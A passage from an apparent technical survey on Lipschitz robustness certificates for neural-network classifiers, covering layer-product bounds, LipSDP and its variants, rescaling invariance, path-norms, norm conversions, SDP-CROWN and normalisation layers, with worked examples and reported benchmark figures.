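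A Lipschitz certificate is exact when the margin falls at the maximum rate, L, all the way to the boundary. The margin 1 − |x| does this from every input. The ratio is 0.5 at x = 0.5, and 0.4 at x = 1.4, where the network predicts B. Signed distance classifiers, described by Brau and colleagues, are networks designed to have this property. In most networks the margin falls more slowly than L for part of the way, so the certificate understates the radius even if L is exact.

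### Multiplying the layers' norms

Nobody can read L off a trained network, but the layers' own constants are easy to find. ReLU has constant 1, because turning negative numbers into zero never moves two numbers farther apart. A bias shifts both inputs by the same amount and drops out of the difference. For a matrix W and Euclidean distances, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. Submultiplicativity then gives, for a network with K layers,

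L ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ × … × ‖W₂‖₂ × ‖W₁‖₂.

This is the layer-product bound, which Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the trivial bound in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. They cite earlier measurements in which it was about 100 times too large in one case and more than 10²⁰ times too large in another.

For the margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights −1 and −1. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius at x = 0 is 0.5, half the exact radius. Multiplying the norms gives a bound for the case where the first layer's output changes in the direction that affects the second layer most. Here that direction is (1, 1), but the first layer turns an input change d into (d, −d), which is at a right angle to it.

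### LipSDP

The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input. A ReLU's output also never decreases when its input increases, and Kuang and colleagues show that using this fact can give a tighter bound. Their example is the function σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. With μ = 3 and λ = 2, its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 5 if the slope of σ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but is at most 3 if the slope must be between 0 and 1.

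Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built this fact into a method called LipSDP. Compare two inputs to the network. Let Δz be the difference between a neuron's values before the ReLU, and Δa the difference after it. Since Δa lies between 0 and Δz,

Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

This inequality is the slope restriction in quadratic form. The goal, that the output change Δf is at most √ρ times the input change Δx, is quadratic too: ρ|Δx|² − |Δf|² ≥ 0. LipSDP assigns a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each neuron and looks for the smallest ρ such that

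ρ|Δx|² − |Δf|² − Σ λᵢ Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and the Δaᵢ, even values that the network could never produce. Every term in the sum is non-negative for the real network, so the goal follows and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A quadratic expression is non-negative for all values exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising ρ under that condition is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

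In the one-input network, let the input change by d and the two hidden outputs by a and b. The neurons' inputs change by d and −d, and the margin changes by −(a + b). With both multipliers equal to 2 and ρ = 1, the expression is

d² − (a + b)² − 2a(d − a) − 2b(−d − b) = (d − a + b)².

A perfect square is never negative, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is its true value. This raises the certified radius at x = 0 from 0.5 to 1. If both neurons have multiplier λ, values of λ below 2 give no bound, because the expression is negative at a = b = 1, d = 0 for every ρ. For λ ≥ 2, the bound is √(λ/2), so λ = 4 gives about 1.41. The solver finds the best value automatically.

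### An invalid variant

The 2019 paper offered three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, which was supposed to make it the most precise. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) reports that LipSDP-Network can fail to give an upper bound, and credits the discovery to *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020).

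The pair multipliers assume that the slope restriction also holds for differences between neurons, so that Δa₁ − Δa₂ lies between 0 and Δz₁ − Δz₂. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is not taken from either paper, is a counterexample. Both neurons' inputs change by the same amount, so Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 0. The assumption then implies that the output never changes, and LipSDP-Network returns a Lipschitz constant of 0. But the function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. If the margin were 0.5 minus this function, the certified radius at x = 0 would be infinite, while the exact radius would be 0.5.

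The other two versions remain valid. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, presents LipSDP with the set of multipliers from the original paper's first lemma, so an implementation based on that description needs a diagonal multiplier matrix, with one multiplier per neuron.

### Deeper networks and other activations

For a deep network, LipSDP combines the inequalities from all layers in one large matrix constraint. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative that any polynomial-time method guarantees, but reports severe scaling problems on networks of practical size.

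*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits the large constraint into one small problem per layer. After each layer, it measures the change with a new quadratic length √(ΔxᵀMΔx), choosing the matrix M so that this length never exceeds the one before. Chaining these inequalities from input to output cancels the intermediate lengths, so the bound is not a product of the layers' norms. In the one-input network, this brings the bound arbitrarily close to 1. In deeper networks, ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers, so its bound can be looser than LipSDP's.

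Kuang and colleagues compared upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gave a bound of 26.78. ECLipsE took just under five minutes to compute a bound of 17.88, which makes every certified radius about 50% larger.

LipSDP requires activations that act on one number at a time and have a slope in a known range. MaxMin does not qualify because it acts on pairs, replacing (x, y) with its maximum and minimum. It never increases Euclidean distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. MaxMin can be rewritten with ReLUs, but Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) report in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that applying LipSDP directly to the rewritten network does not recover this constant. They derive new quadratic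 inequalities for activations like MaxMin.

LipSDP's bound lacks representation invariance because it can change with how the maximum and minimum are written using ReLUs. If the maximum is written as y + ReLU(x − y) and the minimum as y − ReLU(y − x), LipSDP treats the two ReLUs as unrelated and cannot prove a constant below √2. If the minimum is instead written as x − ReLU(x − y), both expressions use the same ReLU, and LipSDP proves a constant of exactly 1 with a multiplier of 2.

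### How hard the exact constant is

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Wang and colleagues study a simpler quantity, the formal global Lipschitz constant, which most global methods bound in practice. It is the largest gradient norm over all on/off patterns of the neurons, including patterns that no input produces. In the one-input network, the margin's slope is −1 or 1 when exactly one of its two neurons is on and 0 otherwise, so the formal constant is 1.

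Computing the formal constant is also NP-hard. With one hidden layer and ℓ2 perturbations, the problem resembles Max-Cut, the task of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Wang and colleagues adapt a known semidefinite relaxation of such problems and prove that it overestimates the formal constant by a factor of at most √(π/2), about 1.25. They also show that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of this relaxation. Earlier hardness results suggest that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the corresponding factor is below 1.783.

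These guarantees do not extend to the true constant. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Jordan and Dimakis that, for ℓ∞ perturbations, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. The two results are compatible because the true constant depends on which patterns can occur, and therefore on the biases, which the formal constant ignores.

### The layer product against the axioms

The product bound scales correctly, since multiplying one layer's weights by t multiplies the bound by |t|, and the scale of the scores then cancels in the certified radius. The bound also composes exactly, since the bound for two networks joined end to end is the product of their separate bounds.

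The product of layer norms can fail to be subadditive when one puts two networks side by side and adds their outputs. Suppose the first network computes ReLU(x) with weights 1 and 1, and the second computes ReLU(−x) with weights −10 and 0.1. Each has a product of 1. The combined network has a first layer of norm √101 and a second layer of norm √1.01, so its product is 10.1, which is more than 1 + 1. Adding the two separate bounds would still give a sound bound. Subadditivity fails because the product depends on how the weights are scaled within each network.

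The product also violates the requirement that a measure of change be zero on constants. Kuang and colleagues give the example

ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

This function, like ReLU(x) followed by ReLU(−x), is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product is 10⁶. If the function were part of a margin that equals 1 at every input, no perturbation could change the decision, but the certified radius would be one millionth.

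A neuron that outputs the same value for every input is called dead. LipSDP does not improve the bound for this dead neuron, which stays at 10⁶, because its inequalities allow each ReLU to pass on its whole input change. Interval bounds, the crudest of the region methods, show that the neuron is dead. The inner neuron's range starts at 0, so the outer neuron's input is at most 0 and its output is exactly 0. Interval bounds can show this because they track the values that neurons take, whereas the product and LipSDP track only differences between values, which do not determine whether a neuron is on.

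### The effect of biases

The same blindness appears in networks with no dead neurons. Kuang and colleagues take an even number d of ReLU neurons, all with input weight 1, and add their outputs with alternating signs:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + …

Each layer has spectral norm √d, so the layer product is d for every choice of biases. If all the biases are 1, neighbouring terms cancel and f is zero everywhere. If they alternate between 1 and −1, each pair of neurons contributes a slope of −1 for x between −1 and 1, so f has slope −d/2 there. With 100 neurons, changing only the biases moves the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 50 while the layer product stays at 100.

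Semidefinite bounds are tighter here but also fail to distinguish the two networks. With 100 neurons, LipSDP gives a bound of 50 for both, which is exact for one and too large by an infinite factor for the other. Its constraint doesn't include the biases, so the bound has to hold for the worst ones. Kuang and colleagues prove a similar result for tanh and conclude that this kind of looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

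For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP's bound can be read more favourably as an estimate of the largest true Lipschitz constant that the network's weights allow under any choice of biases. The formal constant equals this maximum, because biases can always be chosen to produce any given on/off pattern near x = 0. LipSDP-Neuron comes within about 25% of the maximum for ℓ2 perturbations, though the network's actual biases may give a much smaller constant.

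### Training the network to fit the bound

A loose bound on an already trained network need not rule out the method, because training can adapt the network to the bound. Kuang and colleagues prove this in a simplified case, a stack of square matrices without activations that must multiply to the identity. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1) and (0.1, 1) multiply to the identity, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of their norms is 10. The smallest possible product of norms for such a stack is exactly 1, reached when each matrix stretches all directions equally. A large ReLU network also has many sets of weights that compute nearly the same function, so penalising the product of norms during training may tighten the bound with little loss of accuracy. Kuang and colleagues do not prove this for ReLU networks.

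Globally robust (GloRo) networks include the certificate in the training objective. They add an "abstain" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε. Suppose L = 1 and the top two scores are 3 and 1. At ε = 1 the abstain score is about 2.41, so the predicted class wins and the input is certified. At ε = 1.5 the abstain score is about 3.12, so the network abstains. Ordinary classification training on the enlarged set of classes therefore rewards predictions that are both correct and certified.

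Other designers fix L at 1 and make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no layer increases distances. They favour orthogonal matrices, which preserve all Euclidean lengths, so multiplying several of them loses nothing. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such layers:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but they may not reach it, so the constant of 1 is only approximate.
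- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into suitable weights. For example, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ; for 2 × 2 matrices it is a rotation.
- The optimiser itself moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has tiny certificates, so training must also reward large margins. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz network around one photograph. The ordinary network's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

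The choice of activation also affects whether the product of spectral norms matches the true Lipschitz constant. No plain stack of ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 can compute |x|, which is why the product for the one-input network exceeds the true constant. Using the absolute value as the activation, with a weight of 1 before it and −1 after it, gives a product of exactly 1. The residual layer x − 2 ReLU(x) also works, because it equals −|x| and layers of this form are 1-Lipschitz by design. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but whether they can do so for functions with several outputs is an open question.

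Kuang and colleagues replace ReLU with a pair of functions, cos x and sin x. Their slopes, −sin x and cos x, always form a vector of length 1, so such a neuron is never dead. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, since w sin(x + b) equals (w cos b) sin x + (w sin b) cos x. If two such neurons cancel, their combined weights are zero, and the product bound reflects this.

They trained digit classifiers under ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100, enforced with a penalty on the plain layer product. Their networks had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits, and a residual design had the lowest at the three tightest. At the limit of 100, their networks' loss was 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, a design derived from LipSDP. ReLU networks with the same penalty also had lower loss than Sandwich at the three loosest limits, but at the limit of 10 their loss was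 more than seven times higher.

These results support penalising the product instead of computing a more sophisticated bound, at least on a small problem. However, they concern training loss, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit. The experiment did not compare certified accuracy, and a low loss under a limit does not show how close the bound is to the true constant.

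### Certified accuracy and model size

Most recent large models use attention, which mixes the parts of an input with weights that depend on the input itself. Attention in effect multiplies the input by itself, so its slope, like that of x², grows without limit as the input grows. Standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

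*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a Lipschitz-based network up to two billion parameters without using attention, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-based systems had at most 32 million. The network alternates orthogonal matrices with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions in the image, and its activation takes the absolute value of some entries. The table compares it with two earlier designs, LiResNet and BRONet, using the figures reported in the paper, with radii in the ℓ2 norm.

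| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet (2025), with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet (2025), with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
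| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 36/255 is small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number moves by about two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255. At the same radius on ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network leads BRONet by only half a percentage point, with more than 20 times as many parameters. However, BRONet used extra generated images, and without them it reached 37.6%. The gain is clearer at radius 1, but even there the larger network is correct and certified on fewer than one image in four.

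Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of network size. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper helped only up to a point, with certified accuracy at 26.9% for 64 layers and 26.8% for 128. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the number of parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset. More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

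## How rescaling weights, outputs and norms changes a certificate

A Lipschitz certificate divides a margin by a bound computed from the weights to get a distance in some norm. The weights and scores can be rescaled without changing the network's decisions, and the certifier chooses the norm. Changing either scale or the norm can change the certified distance, and the effect depends on which one is changed.

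### Rescaling one hidden unit

In the one-input network with margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), multiply the first hidden unit's input weight by λ > 0 and divide its output weight by λ. Since ReLU(λx) = λ ReLU(x), the function stays the same. The first layer's weights are now λ and −1, and the second layer's are −1/λ and −1, so the product of the spectral norms is

√(λ² + 1) × √(1/λ² + 1) = λ + 1/λ.

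Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the product from 2 to 10.1 and shrinks the certified radius at x = 0 from 0.5 to about 0.099, although the exact radius stays at 1. The layer-product bound is sound for every λ, but it lacks representation invariance. Scaling both hidden units by the same λ would not change the bound, because λ would cancel in the product. The bound grows only when units in the same layer have different scales.

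Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large layer product. They multiply one hidden unit's outgoing weights by λ and divide its incoming weights and bias by λ. The norm of the outgoing matrix then grows in proportion to λ, while the other units' weights keep the norm of the incoming matrix from shrinking to zero. The layer needs a second unit, because with only one the factors λ and 1/λ cancel.

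Rescaling a unit does not change the bound from LipSDP-Neuron, the semidefinite method with one multiplier per neuron. Scaling the unit by λ multiplies its changes before and after the ReLU by λ, so its inequality Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0 gains a factor of λ². Dividing that unit's multiplier by λ² restores the original condition. LipSDP-Layer has a single multiplier for the whole layer, so it cannot compensate for rescaling one unit. In the running example at λ = 10, LipSDP-Neuron still gives the exact constant of 1, while LipSDP-Layer gives 5.05.

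### Searching for the best scaling

All the rescaled networks compute the same function, so the layer product of any one is a valid bound for all of them. One can search for the smallest product, and the bound is sound even if the search stops early.

Kuang and colleagues rescaled their digit classifier, choosing a factor for each of its 200 hidden units. A standard optimiser lowered the layer product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE took 4 minutes 46 seconds to reach 17.88. Rescaling alone achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. They report that the gap almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

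Rescaling cannot remove every kind of looseness. In the one-input network, λ + 1/λ is at least 2, so the smallest product is still twice the true constant.

The search also works for activations such as tanh, for which scaling a unit does change the function, because the scaling factors then enter only the bound. At any input, the network's slope is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation slopes. Diagonal matrices commute, so inserting a scaling on one side of an activation's matrix and its inverse on the other leaves the product unchanged.

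### Multiplying along paths

Another way to avoid the problem is to multiply weights along paths instead of norms of layers. For a network with one output, the path-norm is the product of the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output, summed over all paths. In the running example, the two paths contribute λ × 1/λ = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the path-norm is 2 for every λ.

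*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves that the path-norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant when perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. For plain layered networks, the path-norm never exceeds the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms, and a suitable rescaling makes the two equal. In the running example, that product is 2 at λ = 1 and 11 at λ = 10. For most networks, computing the path-norm takes only one forward pass, with every weight replaced by its absolute value and every input set to 1.

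The product of the layers' norms can be arbitrarily larger than the path-norm. Suppose one hidden unit has input weight 1,000 and output weight 0, while another has input weight 0 and output weight 1,000. Every path from input to output includes a zero weight, so the path-norm is 0, which is correct because the network's output never changes. The product of the layers' norms is 1,000,000.

*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) obtains the same bound by replacing each entry of the layers' matrices with its absolute value and then multiplying the matrices. It also extends the bound to the ℓ1 norm. The method is less suited to ℓ2, because taking absolute values can increase a spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm √2, but taking the absolute values of its entries increases the norm to 2.

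They also describe an older bound, by Combettes and Pesquet, which can be exact at one scaling and loose at another. For a network with one hidden layer it is

½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖).

In the running example, W₂W₁ = 0, so the bound is half the layer product. The bound equals the exact constant, 1, at λ = 1, but is 5.05 at λ = 10.

The same symmetry can also loosen bounds on how much the output changes when the weights change, for instance when they are rounded to save memory. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, show that bounds based on ordinary distances between weights can be arbitrarily pessimistic. Using the smallest distance over all rescalings would fix this, but that distance may be hard to compute. They argue that a good bound should be both invariant to rescaling and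 easy to compute, and they use a distance based on paths.

### Why full invariance is out of reach

Rescaling is only one way to write the same function differently. Adding ReLU(x + 2) to the running example's margin and then subtracting it leaves the function unchanged but raises the path-norm from 2 to 4.

A fast bound cannot be invariant under every rewriting that preserves a network's function, unless P = NP or the bound is positive for a network whose weights are all zero. If a fully invariant bound is 0 for the all-zero network, it must be 0 for every network that computes the zero function. To be sound, it must also be positive for every network that isn't constant. Computing the bound would therefore distinguish the zero function from non-constant functions, which is as hard as 3-SAT.

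The network that encodes a 3-SAT formula shows why. Its first output reaches 1 at true/false inputs only if every clause holds, and its second output is 0 only at true/false inputs. If the formula has m clauses and the inputs are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, consider

ReLU(first output − m × second output − ½).

This function is ½ at any solution and 0 at some other inputs. If the formula has no solution, the function is 0 everywhere, because moving away from a true/false input raises the first output by at most m times the second output. A designer can therefore ask for invariance under rescaling, but not under every change of representation.

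### Rescaling the scores

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that dividing any L-Lipschitz classifier by L gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness. To show how little the constant restricts a classifier, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels and reached 99.96% accuracy, which the network could only do by memorising the labels, since they have no pattern to learn.

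A small Lipschitz constant is therefore no evidence of robustness unless the margins are large in comparison.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) considers temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a number T after training so that the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. T divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius stays the same and the network becomes no more robust.

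Scale matters during training because the usual loss functions depend on the absolute size of the scores. Chiron and colleagues found that a network trained with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was best calibrated when they multiplied its scores by about 1.85. If the limit on the constant affected only the scale of the scores, a network trained with a limit of 1.85 should also have been well calibrated, but among networks trained with different limits, the best calibrated had a limit of about 32. Chiron and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the lower accuracy of the 1-Lipschitz network. Describing a network as trained "with constant 1" is therefore incomplete without the scale used in the loss.

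### Converting between norms

Rescaling weights or scores leaves the exact robust radius alone. Changing the norm changes the perturbation set, and with it the exact radius.

Suppose the largest entry of a perturbation δ has absolute value M, and δ has d entries. The sum of the squared entries is at least M² and at most dM², so

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every change whose ℓ∞ norm is at most r/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.009, or 2.3/255. An ℓ∞ radius of r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r, so converting the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to ℓ∞ and back reduces it to about 0.009.

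Monotonicity makes both conversions sound, because each replaces a perturbation set with a smaller one inside it. But the ranking of networks may not survive. Suppose that, on these images, two networks have the margins

A: 0.5 − δ₁

B: 1 − (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/√d.

Networks A and B have exact ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1, so B looks twice as robust. Their exact ℓ∞ radii are 0.5 and about 0.018, so A looks about 28 times as robust. Network B also shows that no bound based on the ℓ2 radius alone can improve the factor √d, since its two radii differ by exactly that factor.

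### Putting a box around a ball

A similar factor can arise inside a verifier. Linear bounds such as CROWN give each neuron's input a separate range, and together these ranges form a box. The smallest box around a Euclidean ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n ρ from the centre, so a verifier that uses the box includes perturbations that the adversary cannot make.

The effect is easy to calculate for the function −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(xₙ) on the ball of radius 1 around zero. Because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the function equals

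−(x₁ + … + xₙ)/2 − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/2.

Linear bounds keep the first part and replace the sum of absolute values with its largest value, which is n over the box and √n over the ball. With n = 100, the first part is at least −5 on the ball. Using the box's value for the sum gives a lower bound of −5 − 50 = −55, and using the ball's value gives −5 − 5 = −10, the true minimum.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) add this correction to linear bound propagation in *SDP-CROWN*. They derive the constant term from a semidefinite relaxation of the ball, using one extra parameter per layer instead of the roughly n² that ordinary semidefinite methods need for a layer of n neurons. Every positive value of the parameter gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can adjust it along with the slopes. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, they prove that the constant term is the best possible and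 improves on the box's constant term by at most a factor of √n. For other centres and deeper networks, they rely on experiments.

The table shows the percentage of 200 test images that the network classified correctly and each method certified. GCP-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier with additional constraints. The last column gives an upper limit on this percentage, obtained from attacks.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Layer product | SDP-CROWN | Attack limit |
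|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1 | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

On the last network, which has 2.47 million parameters, the layer product took about a second and still certified far more images than α-CROWN or GCP-CROWN. The product is a crude bound, but it measures Euclidean distance directly. However, Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which favours the product. SDP-CROWN did better than the product on every network they tested, but GCP-CROWN and a full semidefinite method both certified more images than SDP-CROWN on the fully connected network. The semidefinite method certified 53%, taking about 0.3 hours per image.

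### The units of the input

Many networks standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation s. A radius r in standardised units is then rs in the original units. If s = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.2 in standardised units covers changes of up to 0.05 in pixel values. Reporting 0.2 as the pixel radius would overstate it fourfold and make the certificate false, even though the calculation was sound. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, a ball in standardised units is an ellipsoid in pixel units, and the certified pixel radius is r times the smallest standard deviation. Treating standardisation as the network's first layer avoids these errors.

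Lipschitz constants also depend on how the inputs are scaled. Kuang and colleagues used normalised images in their rescaling experiment but pixel values between 0 and 1 when comparing training methods. A Lipschitz constant of 20 may therefore represent different sensitivities to pixel changes in the two experiments, even though both use the same digits.

In a third experiment, they trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, to be 1-Lipschitz in the norm ‖U⁻¹x‖₂, where U is a matrix the network learns. Their design had 12–24% less reconstruction error than principal component analysis, the standard linear method. But principal component analysis is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, while a network that is 1-Lipschitz in a learned norm can have a large Euclidean Lipschitz constant. For example, if U is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, the map that sends (x₁, x₂)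 to (10x₂, x₁/10) preserves the learned norm but stretches some Euclidean distances tenfold.

### Relative change

To avoid units, we can divide the change in an output by the size of the output. For a smooth function of one input, the relative sensitivity at x is |f′(x)|/|f(x)|. It has degree 0, but it is not subadditive. The functions 1 + x and −1 + x both have relative sensitivity 1 at x = 0. Their sum, 2x, is zero at x = 0 but has slope 2, so its relative sensitivity is infinite. Adding a constant to the output also changes the relative sensitivity, which at x = 0 falls from 1 for 1 + x to 0.01 for 100 + x.

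For a margin, this dependence on the constant is desirable, because adding a constant to a margin really does move the decision boundary. The ratio L/m of a Lipschitz constant to a margin is a relative measure, and its inverse is the certified radius. It satisfies a different rule for sums. If two networks predict the same class, both margins are positive and

(L₁ + L₂)/(m₁ + m₂) ≤ max(L₁/m₁, L₂/m₂).

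Adding the two networks' scores therefore never gives a smaller certified radius than the worse network has alone. The counterexample with 1 + x and −1 + x does not contradict this, because those margins have opposite signs at x = 0, so the networks predict different classes there.

Relative measures also suit positive quantities for which proportional errors matter. A one-megawatt error in a forecast of electricity demand is serious for a village but negligible for a city. The ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input does not depend on the units of either, and the ratio for a composition is the product of the ratios for its parts. For positive x, the ratios for x² and x³ are 2 and 3, and the ratio for their composition, x⁶, is 6. This measure works well for a chain of calculations but poorly for sums whose terms may cancel.

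### Averaging over dimensions

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is never below the spectral norm, so it can be used in a certificate. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of inputs, makes matrices of different sizes look comparable but removes this guarantee. For the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂, the Frobenius norm and the Lipschitz constant are both 5, while the divided norm is 5/√2, about 3.5. Adding two inputs with weight zero lowers the divided norm to 2.5, although the function is as sensitive as before. A monotone measure would not fall, because the adversary can now change more inputs. A developer could therefore lower the divided norm by adding a blank border to every image.

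A sound way to average over dimensions is to measure the perturbation by its root mean square, which is its Euclidean length divided by √d. The worst-case change per unit of root mean square is the Lipschitz constant multiplied by √d. In the example, adding the blank inputs raises it from 7.1 to 10, because the same root mean square now allows a longer perturbation, and the adversary can apply all of it to the two inputs that matter. The root mean square is useful for comparing perturbations across image sizes. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 has a root mean square of about 0.018 on 3,072 numbers, but only about 0.0026 on the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image.

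Dimension-based factors also appear inside networks. *LipSSD* (2026) describes an object detector with a limited Lipschitz constant. One version of the detector multiplies the outputs of convolutional layers by √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-in and fan-out are the numbers of a layer's incoming and outgoing connections. A layer with fan-in 64 and fan-out 256 gets a factor of 2. The scaling improves performance but raises the network's Lipschitz constant, so a certificate that omitted the factors could be unsound.

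### Normalisation layers

Dividing a vector by its own length has no finite Lipschitz constant. The points (t, 0) and (−t, 0) are 2t apart, but after division they become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. The ratio of the distances is 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero.

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, performs a similar division. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by √(v + η), where v is their variance and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its steepest slope is 1/√η, which is about 316 for η = 0.00001. In a network with 24 such layers, normalisation alone would contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰ to the layer product.

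The slope of the normalisation is much smaller where the variance is not close to zero. For example, it is below 2 if the standard deviation of a layer's values stays above 0.5 throughout the perturbation set. Certificates for these networks therefore need to bound the slope over a region instead of using a global constant. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) likewise proves Lipschitz bounds for several basic components of a standard transformer only on bounded regions.

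Normalisation adds another way to rescale the weights. When η is negligible, multiplying the preceding layer's weights and biases by 10 barely changes the normalised values, so no other layer needs a compensating change, but the layer product becomes ten times as large.

Batch normalisation is easier to handle because, once training ends, it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each feature instead of calculating them from the current input. In their work on path-norms, Gonon and colleagues treat it as an ordinary layer of weights and biases. Batch normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant can be large. If a feature had a standard deviation of 0.01 during training and the layer applies no further scaling, batch normalisation multiplies every change in that feature by about 100.

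## Which spectral quantities measure worst-case sensitivity

The layer-product bound multiplies spectral norms. Researchers also judge networks by many other numbers computed from eigenvalues or singular values. An eigenvalue of a square matrix A is a number λ for which Av = λv for some non-zero vector v. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Matrices with two rows are enough to show which of these numbers can safely go into a certificate.

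### The spectral radius

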